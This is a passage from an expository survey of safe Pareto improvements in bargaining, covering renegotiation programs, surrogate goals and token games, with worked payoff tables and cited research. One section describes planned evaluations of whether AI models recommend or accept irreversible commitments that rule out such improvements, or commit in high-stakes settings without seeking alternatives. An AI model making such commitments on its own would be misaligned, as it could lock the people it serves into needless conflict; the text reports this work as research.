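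Player 1 may not be sure of that, since player 2 might already have committed. A slightly worse fallback helps when player 1 is unsure. Suppose a clash leads to slot 3 with probability 0.9 and to no meeting otherwise, so each player expects 0.9 from a clash. If player 2 looks at player 1's commitment first, they prefer to concede and get 1. If player 2 has already committed to slot 2 without looking, and their program accepts the fallback, they expect 0.9 instead of 0.

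But player 2 may decide not to look. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni describes an agent, Alice, who registers her program on a trusted server, where another agent, Bob, could read it before he commits. Alice has a reason to add a clause that demands more if Bob looked first, because someone who looks is probably planning to adapt to what he finds.

Suppose Alice demands 60% from anyone who looked, and conflict is again worth 10. If Bob looks, he gets 40. If he commits to 50% without looking, he gets 50 if Alice's program has this clause and demands only 50% from those who didn't look. He gets 10 if she demands 60% from everyone. He therefore prefers not to look if he thinks the clause is more than 75% likely.

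DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) makes such choices part of the bargaining. Before the agents know each other's final programs, each can do three kinds of things at any time:

- commit to some constraints on its program, which can go as far as settling on a single one;
- open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for instance by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

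An agent might close its channels because it can't yet make the sophisticated commitment it wants. The other agent might want to lock in a high demand in the meantime, but only if this would influence the first agent's behaviour. By closing its channels, the first agent tries to show that a high demand wouldn't influence it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since the other agent may do the same.

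The model drops several assumptions of the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, including that agents commit simultaneously, make complete commitments all at once, and can commit to complex counterfactual behaviour. It describes the situation but includes no theorem about whether agents in it would choose to renegotiate.

According to DiGiovanni's agenda, unpublished work suggests that the core argument for renegotiation doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but this needs a more precise check. The answer affects when developers should act, because if SPIs are harder to incentivise once one side has committed, waiting too long could rule them out.

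### Correlated choices

Independence can also fail even when neither player sees anything about the other. Two AI systems built in similar ways might reason alike, so each could treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Under some decision theories, an agent should take such evidence into account.

In the example with the 60% demands, suppose a system thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will lock in its demand if the system waits, and a higher chance if the system locks in its own. Waiting is still worth 48. Locking in is worth more only if the other's chance of locking in is below 24% in that case. A correlation that raises the chance from 20% to 25% is therefore enough to make the system wait.

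Correlation doesn't always favour peace or renegotiation. The proofs of Proposition 2 and Theorem 3 compare two programs while holding beliefs about the opponent fixed, but under correlation, a player's decision to renegotiate might change those beliefs. The player could become more confident that the opponent will renegotiate too, since a similar opponent probably would, but could also expect higher demands if players who renegotiate tend to demand more because they count on the fallback. The existing proofs don't establish which effect is larger.

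DiGiovanni doubts that correlation will reliably prevent clashes. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, he argues that agents who endorse the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or approximate ideal reasoning differently. Even agents who are alike in all these respects could have different information when they commit. He finds it more plausible that there will be clusters of similar agents who can predict each other but not agents outside their cluster.

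According to the agenda, advanced AI systems might also be able to make their commitments depend on the beliefs or decision theory that produced the other's commitment, and not only on the commitment itself. This would help a player check foreknowledge independence, which the player can't do by reading a program's text. The agenda lists this as a more speculative extension but does not yet analyse it.

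### When payoffs are private

A renegotiation function has to return outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the ones they replace, so whoever writes it needs to know both players' payoffs. If player 2 would secretly rather not meet than meet in slot 3, the slot-3 rule makes player 2 worse off after a mismatch. Player 2 can refuse the rule, but player 1 may not know whether player 2 is refusing because slot 3 is worse than not meeting or because player 2 is holding out for slot 2.

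The lottery that replaces a war has the same weakness. Suppose the territory is worth 100, fighting costs each country 10, and only country A knows how strong it is. With probability 1/4, A is strong and would win with probability 0.8. Otherwise, A is weak and would win with probability 0.4.

| | War | Lottery that matches A's true chances |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 70, 10 | 80, 20 |
| A is weak | 30, 50 | 40, 60 |

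The matching lottery would spare both countries the damage from fighting, but B can't tell which lottery matches. A strong A accepts only a lottery that gives it at least a 70% chance of the territory. A weak A would pretend to be strong to get that lottery too. B would get at most 30 from it but expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 from war, so B refuses and a strong A fights.

A could show B the plans of its defences to prove its strength. But suppose B could use the plans in the war to reduce A's chance of winning to 0.5, making war worth 40 to each country. B would then rather fight for 40 than accept 20 from the lottery. If A is strong, it is better off keeping the plans secret and getting 70 from war.

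*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies commitments that control the disclosure of private information as well as the action. Applied to this example, a strong A's program would work as follows:

1. Read B's program.
2. If B's program is bound to accept the 80% lottery on seeing proof that A is strong, disclose the plans and take part in the lottery.
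3. Otherwise, disclose nothing and fight.

B's program commits B to the lottery before A reveals the plans, so B can't use them against A. The payoffs rise from (70, 10) to (80, 20).

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, commitments of this kind have equilibria that are efficient given the facts that were private at the start. They also construct programs that carry out these commitments in approximate equilibria, where no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating. Neither result shows how players who prefer different equilibria would settle on one.

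DiGiovanni and colleagues think it should be possible to use this framework to construct SPIs for players with private information, but they don't do so. They add that the problem is more complicated when one player moves first, because the decision to use a renegotiation program could itself reveal something. For example, a country's offer to avoid war might suggest that it expects to do badly in one. DiGiovanni's 2026 model also leaves out private information, though he doesn't expect including it to change the overall case for SPIs.

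### Laws, contracts and AI systems

No existing institution meets all these requirements, but some meet a few of them. One is a law that takes effect only if other jurisdictions pass similar laws. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined to decide the election. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig and colleagues, 2023) draws on the compact for a climate policy in which each country would commit to emission cuts that depend on other countries' cuts.

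Such laws are public, and courts can enforce them. They can also depend on each other. If two countries each promise to cut emissions by 10% provided the other does, their promises are consistent with both cutting and with neither cutting. A rule that puts the largest consistent cuts into force would make both countries cut. Other requirements are harder to meet, because a later parliament can repeal a law, countries legislate at different times, and the text of a law doesn't show what the legislature would have offered if no other country had been willing to make a conditional promise.

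Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, come closer to a program game. Anyone can read the code of a typical public contract, and the network runs it without further consent from the parties. On the Ethereum blockchain, users pay for each step of computation up to a limit, so every run ends. But a contract controls only what is on the blockchain, such as digital money, so it can hold a deposit that a country would lose by going to war but can't stop the country's army.

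Transactions also arrive one after another, so the second player could read the first player's contract before writing one. To prevent this, both players can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their program, then reveal the text once both fingerprints are public. The fingerprint hides the text but exposes any later change to it. The players also need a penalty for refusing to reveal the text, since a player who dislikes the other's program might otherwise back out.

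DiGiovanni (2026) suggests that AI systems might in future have tools that make a model's commitments verifiable from its internal workings, and software around the model that keeps its original commitments separate from a renegotiation wrapper. The wrapper would make it easier to recognise a renegotiation program and find its default, as lines 1 and 2 require.

### Testing AI models for commitments that rule out SPIs

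An AI system that could use SPIs may still make an earlier commitment that rules them out. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of developers who strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask.

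In the agenda it published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models for several kinds of failure. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment that rules out SPIs, or agree to one because a user asks. It might fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, misjudge whether a proposal is an SPI, or commit in a high-stakes situation without using the time and tools it has to look for alternatives. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents.

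*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests, next steps based on early attempts, and a rough account of what should count as an unambiguous failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Summer Update 2026* that it has posted a brief report on its first evaluations of whether models are willing to make such commitments. The update gives no failure rates, and the Center says it is still building a separate benchmark of how well models understand SPIs.

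The agenda offers only an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. According to the agenda, clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unclear how much the behaviour of current models will reveal about later ones.

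## Changing the game that delegates play

A renegotiation program depends on knowing what the other player would have demanded. The SPIs that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced don't need this, because they change the game before anyone makes a demand. Each player sends a delegate, and together the players restrict which actions the delegates may choose and change the payoffs the delegates pursue. The delegates bargain as hard as they otherwise would, but a clash between them does less harm to the players.

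### The Demand Game

The main example is the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia over a desert. Each country can demand the desert or leave it to the other, and can do either with or without an army. If both arm and demand the desert, they go to war. A country that arms but doesn't demand the desert gives it up and defends its own territory. If only one country is armed, it can invade the other.

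In Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, if both countries have armies and only one demands the desert, that country gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If neither demands it, each gets 1. To fill in the rest of the table, suppose war gives each country −3, and an invasion gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same as when both do, except that if both demand the desert, they have a harmless quarrel and get 1 each instead of going to war. Aliceland chooses the row.

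| | Armed demand | Armed restraint | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed restraint | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed restraint | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever it thinks best for the country. The instructions are public and binding, and the commissions then play the game in the usual way, without making further commitments.

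Unlike the players in a program game, the parliaments are unable or unwilling to estimate how likely their commissions are to end up at war. They therefore can't tell whether a fixed agreement, such as mutual restraint, would be better in expectation than leaving the decision to the commissions.

They can still improve on the default by instructing both commissions to choose only unarmed actions and to treat two unarmed demands as if they led to war.

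| Who demands the desert | Payoffs the commissions pursue | Payoffs to the countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A parliament could enforce the second instruction by paying its commission according to the middle column. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, because otherwise one country could keep its army and invade.

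The SPI needs the second instruction as well as the first. If the commissions had no armies and pursued the countries' real payoffs, demanding the desert would be better for each country whatever the other did. It would get 1 instead of 0 if the other demanded, and 2 instead of 1 if the other refrained. Both would therefore always demand, and the result would always be (1, 1). A country that would have won the desert under the default instructions would be worse off, so disarming alone is not an SPI.

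### What the parliaments assume about their commissions

The argument that no country loses relies on two assumptions about how the commissions play.

- *Dominated actions don't matter.* An action is strictly dominated if another action gives its player more whatever the others do. Delegates never choose such an action, and removing it doesn't change what they choose.
- *Games with the same structure are played in the same way.* Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs, that is, multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. If neither game contains a strictly dominated action, delegates make corresponding choices in both.

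In the Demand Game, having an army is better than not having one whatever the other country does. The first assumption therefore implies that the commissions play the original game as if it contained only the two armed actions. This reduced game has the same payoffs that the new instructions give the commissions, with unarmed actions in place of armed ones. The second assumption then implies that the commissions make an unarmed demand under the new instructions exactly when they would have made an armed one under the old. The new instructions replace each possible outcome with one at least as good for both countries.

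Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of link between two games an outcome correspondence. Write Π(G) for the outcome the delegates reach in game G, which the players needn't be able to predict. A correspondence Φ assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of another game G′. It holds if

Π(G′) ∈ Φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

If G leads to some outcome, then G′ leads to one of the outcomes that Φ assigns to that outcome. Correspondences can be chained, as in the two steps above. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that G′ is an SPI on G if and only if some correspondence from G to G′ holds and never makes a player worse off. The players can therefore compare two games whose outcomes they can't predict.

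Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent with each other by imagining delegates who each own a book with one page for every possible game structure. A delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, and plays the action recommended there. The recommendations may be good or bad, and those in the two delegates' books may conflict and lead to war, but the outcome, whether war or agreement, will be the same in every game with that structure.

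Real delegates could violate either assumption. The first becomes implausible if they can make their own commitments or play the game repeatedly, since people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate even though defection is dominant in a single round. The second leaves out labels, which can make one option a focal point. Two commissions may well think differently about an army at the border than about a politician with a flag, even if the payment schedule is identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should be part of the description of the game, but they don't formalise it.

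### How hard it is to find one

The proof suggests searching for SPIs by removing the dominated actions and then trying to replace each remaining action with an action of the full game. Every combination of replacements must be at least as good for every player as the combination it replaces. The delegates' payoffs don't restrict this search, because the players can copy them from the original game.

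If the full game has m actions across all players and ℓ of them survive the removal, a search takes time on the order of m^ℓ, which is manageable when ℓ is small. In general, deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete. A proposed SPI is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The NP-completeness result holds for two players, and for SPIs that change only one player's instructions. It applies to games given as a full table of payoffs, and to SPIs that players can prove with the two assumptions alone.

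The search is hard because every replacement has to be an outcome of the original game, and changing one action changes a whole row or column of outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider delegates who choose between meaningless labels, which the players then translate into any lottery over real outcomes. This lets the players replace one bad outcome without changing the others. For instance, they can tell the commissions to play the original game on paper, then replace war with mutual restraint. In this setting, an SPI exists whenever the delegates might reach an outcome that a lottery could improve on for everyone, and a computer can check this condition quickly.

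Even with this freedom, requiring safety can rule out changes that would raise both players' expected payoffs. In one of their examples, the delegates might end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4), while a third option gives both players 3. If the first two are equally likely, each player expects 2 and would do better on average by always taking the third option. But no SPI can do this, because the player who would have received 4 would get only 3.

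### One-sided changes and surrogate goals

Sometimes one player can create an SPI alone. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two players send robots that can each work on project 1 or project 2 and do better on the same one. Robot 1 also chooses whether to steal from a shared resource, and robot 2 whether to guard it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print the payoffs:

| | Guard, project 1 | Guard, project 2 | Open, project 1 | Open, project 2 |
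|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, project 1 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, project 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Refrain, project 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Refrain, project 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

Stealing is dominant for robot 1, so robot 2 expects theft and guards. The robots therefore end up in the top left quarter of the table, where they still have to settle on a project.

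Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal. Robot 2 then does better to leave the resource open, which moves the robots to the bottom right quarter. But if robot 1 kept player 1's real payoffs, it would never do worse with project 1 than with project 2, and would sometimes do much better. Player 2 could reasonably fear that robot 1 will insist on project 1 more often than before. So player 1 also tells its robot to value the four outcomes at 4, 1, 1 and 2, as in the top left quarter. Player 2's payoffs are each 1 higher than in that quarter, which doesn't change the structure of the game. The robots have the same disagreement about projects as before, but both players gain however the robots resolve it, and player 2 doesn't have to commit to anything.

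Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. SPIs grew out of an attempt to make the idea of surrogate goals more rigorous and general.

Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 from a company and threatens to burn down a warehouse worth 100 to it. Carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer 5. An agent negotiates for the company and gives in with probability 0.4. The company gives the agent a surrogate goal by making it also treat the burning of a worthless shed as a loss of 100. The shed is easier to burn and would cost the blackmailer only 4.

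| Threat | Blackmailer's expected payoff | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the warehouse | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 | −0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −64 |
| Burn the shed | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 | −0.4 × 10 = −4 |

The blackmailer switches to threatening the shed because the company pays just as often and the threat costs less to carry out. When the company's agent refuses, the company now loses only a shed.

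For this to work, the agent has to give in equally often to both threats. If it gives in to threats against the shed with probability s, they are worth 14s − 4 to the blackmailer, which is more than 1 only if s is above about 36%. If the agent gives in less often than that, the blackmailer goes back to threatening the warehouse. If it gives in more often, say 60% of the time, the company pays more often and blackmail becomes more profitable.

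Equal treatment is not quite enough, because the lower cost of attacking the shed may attract new blackmailers. Threatening the warehouse is profitable if the agent gives in more than 33.3% of the time, while threatening the shed is profitable above 28.6%. Without the surrogate goal, blackmailers would not have threatened a company whose agent gives in 30% of the time. With it, that company loses 3 on average. The company can reduce this risk by choosing a surrogate that is only slightly cheaper to attack. At a cost of 4.9, the threshold is 32.9%.

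Kovarik's worry applies here too. If the blackmailer suspects that the owners have told the agent to stand firm because the shed is worthless, the warehouse is in danger again.

### The justification gap

An SPI on the default instructions is better than those instructions, but players can give their delegates many other instructions, and one of those might be better than the SPI. Oesterheld has pointed out that this leaves a gap in the case for surrogate goals and SPIs.

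To see the gap in the Demand Game, suppose Aliceland does have probabilities after all. It expects the default instructions to lead to war with probability 0.2, mutual restraint with probability 0.2, Aliceland getting the desert with probability 0.3, and Bobbesia getting it with probability 0.3. The default is then worth 0.2 to Aliceland, and the SPI is worth 1. But Aliceland could also publicly order its commission to make an armed demand whatever happens. A commission in Bobbesia that is free to respond does best to give way. If Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will give way with probability 0.9, this order is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so Aliceland prefers it to both the SPI and the default.

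One reply is that Aliceland is too optimistic in expecting Bobbesia to give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who commits first often can't count on the other to respond in its own best interest. They point to the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second person will accept almost nothing, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split. Countries too may have a reputation for resisting coercion, or may have committed to retaliate against commitments that leave them worse off. They have no such reason to resist an SPI. In the example, the order is better than the SPI only if Bobbesia gives way more than 80% of the time. This reply therefore depends on Aliceland's beliefs about Bobbesia, which an SPI was supposed to make unnecessary.

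Another reply is that adopting an SPI can be an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt Tennenholtz's construction so that each commission plays the modified game if the two countries' instructions match and otherwise makes an armed demand. They prove that such instructions can support any SPI in equilibrium, provided the default gives each player at least the payoff the others could force that player down to. But like Tennenholtz's theorem, this result doesn't explain why players would choose one equilibrium over the many others.

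The most direct reply is to define SPIs over everything a player might submit, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do. In their framework, "always make an armed demand" is just another default program, and Aliceland can add a fallback to it. If the 10% of cases where Bobbesia stands firm then end in an outcome worth 1 instead of war, the instruction becomes worth 1.9. Whichever instruction Aliceland likes best, its renegotiating version is at least as good, so the comparison covers every rival instruction. This reply works only if the assumptions about beliefs behind renegotiation hold, which Oesterheld and Conitzer don't need for their weaker claim.

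### Commitments that anyone can check afterwards

The parliaments also have to trust the commissions to pursue the payoffs they were told to pursue. This may be reasonable for software or for people on performance contracts, but Alice may care about her country whatever her contract says. In many conflicts, the people who decide also bear the consequences, and others can't observe their motives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study commitments that others can verify by watching the game, so that a court can enforce them or a player who breaks them can lose reputation. The players can play the modified game themselves, without delegates.

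The simplest such commitment is to give up some actions. In a version of the robot example without the choice of project, robot 1 steals, robot 2 guards, and the payoffs are (1, 2). If player 1 gives up stealing, robot 2 stops guarding and the payoffs become (4, 4). But giving up armies in the Demand Game fails because the players then pursue their real payoffs and both demand the desert.

Deciding whether a game has any SPI of this kind is again NP-complete, even if only one of two players gives up actions. Checking a particular proposal is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Experts think that problem is easier than NP-complete ones, but nobody knows how to solve it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input).

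Token games are more flexible. The players agree on a second game whose moves mean nothing in themselves, and commit to real actions that depend on its outcome. Each player writes a move on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. If the agreement calls for a lottery, they use a public source of randomness so anyone can check the result.

### A dispute over a seaway

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that share a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim either the whole seaway, including the other's waters, or only the disputed part, and can make the claim by announcement or with its navy.

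| | All, announce | All, navy | Part, announce | Part, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, announce | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| All, navy | 8, −1 | −100, −100 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Part, announce | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Part, navy | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better for each country than either way of claiming everything, whatever the other country does. So only the outcomes in the bottom right quarter remain. Each country may hope to be the only one to send its navy, which is worth 5 to it. If both are confident of getting 5, no fixed agreement can satisfy them, because no outcome gives the two countries more than 7 in total.

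They can agree on a token game in which each payoff v from that quarter becomes 0.6v + 2:

| Token moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | How the countries produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Both claim everything: 20% both announce, 40% only the first sends its navy, 40% only the second does |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim everything: 2/3 only the first sends its navy, 1/3 only the second does |
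| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The reverse |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Both claim part: half the time both announce, otherwise both send their navies |

(The paper prints −5.5 for the last payoff, but its own rule gives −4.) The countries use outcomes they could never have reached by default. If both countries claim everything and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8, but without a commitment, neither can trust the other to claim everything without sending its navy.

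The token game has the same structure as the quarter it replaces, so by the second assumption, the countries play it in the same way. Every outcome is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces. Even a clash is less bad, but it must still be terrible. If a clash gave (3, 3) instead, each country would do better by sending the navy than by announcing, whatever the other did, so both would always send it. Renegotiation programs can make a clash harmless because their code already fixes the default demands, whereas players in a token game choose their moves knowing the new payoffs.

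This limits what token games can achieve. Like any SPI, a token game has to leave the payoffs of efficient outcomes unchanged. Rescaling is linear, so if it leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. With two players, a token game therefore can't be an SPI if undominated actions can produce two different efficient pairs of payoffs. The Scheduling Game has two such pairs, (3, 1) and (1, 3), and none of its actions are dominated. So no token game improves on it, although the slot-3 rule does.

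On the other hand, if the players can use lotteries, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable token game exists. If each token outcome has to stand for a single real outcome, this still holds for any fixed number of players. The problem becomes NP-complete if the game is given in a compressed form that lists only nonzero payoffs.

### Burning, paying and betting

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) allows players three further kinds of commitment to make token games work more often. One example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2 than conceding, so they never concede by default.

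| Token moves | Original payoffs | With burning | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −9, −5.5 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

An ordinary token game can't improve on this. The outcome (1, 5) is efficient, so it has to stay as it is. Player 1's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 5, and any rescaling that keeps it fixed lowers the payoffs on one side of it. So only player 2 can gain, and player 2's payoffs have to move towards 5. But the crash is the only outcome that gives player 1 as little as −9, so the players can't make the crash better for player 2 without also making it better for player 1.

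Burning utility solves this problem. The players commit to a milder outcome, in which each gets −5.5, and player 1 then destroys 3.5 of its own payoff. Without this burning, player 1 would fear the crash less than before, and the players could no longer expect their delegates to play the game in the same way. In two-player games where ordinary token games fail, burning can help only one of the players.

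The players can achieve more if they can pay each other, because they can then use the option of conceding, which has a total payoff of 8, and divide this total as they like. If only player 1 dares in the token game, player 2 concedes in the real one and player 1 pays 3, so the payoffs are (5, 3). Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, and both players gain. The method assumes that players can transfer utility without loss and never run out of it.

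Without the option of conceding, payments don't help either, because every outcome except the crash then totals 6, and dividing the same total differently would hurt someone. In such games, the players can sell a contract to an outsider. They agree to play an outcome worth 6 in total whatever happens in the token game, and to make payments that leave each of them with exactly the original payoffs. If both dare, the original payoffs add up to −18, so they pay the contract holder 24. The players never crash, but both daring still leaves them as badly off as a crash would, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid it.

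The players gain from the sale. If the buyer expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, and each player gets 1/3 on top of whatever happens in the token game. Only the buyer needs to estimate probabilities, and the buyer also takes on an ordinary gamble. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a crash more likely. The buyer must not influence the players, and the price stays hidden until after the game so that it doesn't change what they expect of each other.

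The method also works for the Scheduling Game if its players can make payments. A mismatch has a total payoff of 0 and slots 1 and 2 have a total of 4, so the contract pays the buyer 4 after a mismatch and 2 after a meeting in slot 3. If the buyer thinks a mismatch has probability 0.5 and slot 3 has probability 0.1, the contract sells for up to 2.2. In general, the method fails only if the players can't find a buyer, or if all outcomes in play have the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher one.

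### How often the methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often each method produces an SPI. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1, and removed the dominated actions. For each game and method, they looked for the SPI with the largest gain in total payoff, treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely. They left out contracts with outsiders. The baseline is an agreement on a single outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that is at least as good for both players as everything that could happen by default.

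| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Changed instructions to delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Changed instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
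| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments work more often than changed instructions with payments, but in 71% of the games where they work, only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing by agreeing, but has no reason to put effort into it and may hold out for a share of the gain. If we count only the games where both can gain, the advantage shrinks to about one percentage point.

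The methods also differ in how much room they leave for conflict over which SPI to choose. For games where the players prefer different SPIs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld calculated the share of their largest possible gain that players get if the other side's favourite is chosen. The average was 46% for changed instructions, 15% for token games and 9% for token games with payments. Payments make more SPIs possible, but they also let each player propose one that gives them nearly all of the gain. The calculation assumes that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other, so real negotiations could be harder.

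The results were similar when the payoffs came from a normal distribution. If delegates also avoid actions dominated by a lottery over other actions, more actions are eliminated, and the share of games with an SPI rises by 11% to 54% in relative terms, depending on the method. Despite NP-completeness, an ordinary search found the best instructions for delegates in acceptable time for games of these sizes.

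Random payoffs are a rough guide to real disputes. Many of the games in which an SPI exists have little in common with a war over a desert, and random payoffs almost never produce a game like the Demand Game, where the unarmed outcomes exactly mirror the armed ones. The experiments also involved no players, so they show how often an SPI exists if people play similar games alike, but they don't test whether people do.

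### Relying on similar play instead of readable programs

Compared with renegotiation, these methods require less insight into the other player and a stronger assumption about behaviour.

| Method | What others have to verify | What the players assume |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions to delegates | The delegates' permitted actions and the payoffs they pursue | Delegates play games with the same structure alike |
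| Token game | The token moves and the actions that follow | The players themselves do so |
| Renegotiation program | The default program and the rule for improving on it | Opponents respond to the program as they would to its default |

Two countries could replace a dispute with a token game played with paper, a coin and a court. Neither needs to know how the other would have behaved in the dispute, because each expects the other to behave the same way in the game. But if one country chooses to use its navy more readily when it only has to write "navy" on a piece of paper, the game could leave the other country worse off than the dispute would have.

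Sauerberg and Oesterheld also analyse an intermediate method, which draws on work by DiGiovanni and colleagues. All players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to replace the resulting outcome with a better one. They might be able to reveal this because, for instance, each had planned to follow a published recommendation. An SPI then exists whenever an outcome that could occur is inefficient, and finding one takes only polynomial time. The players don't need the assumption about similar games, since the default outcome is known and no second game takes place. But as with renegotiation programs, they need reliable evidence of each other's defaults, which token games don't require.
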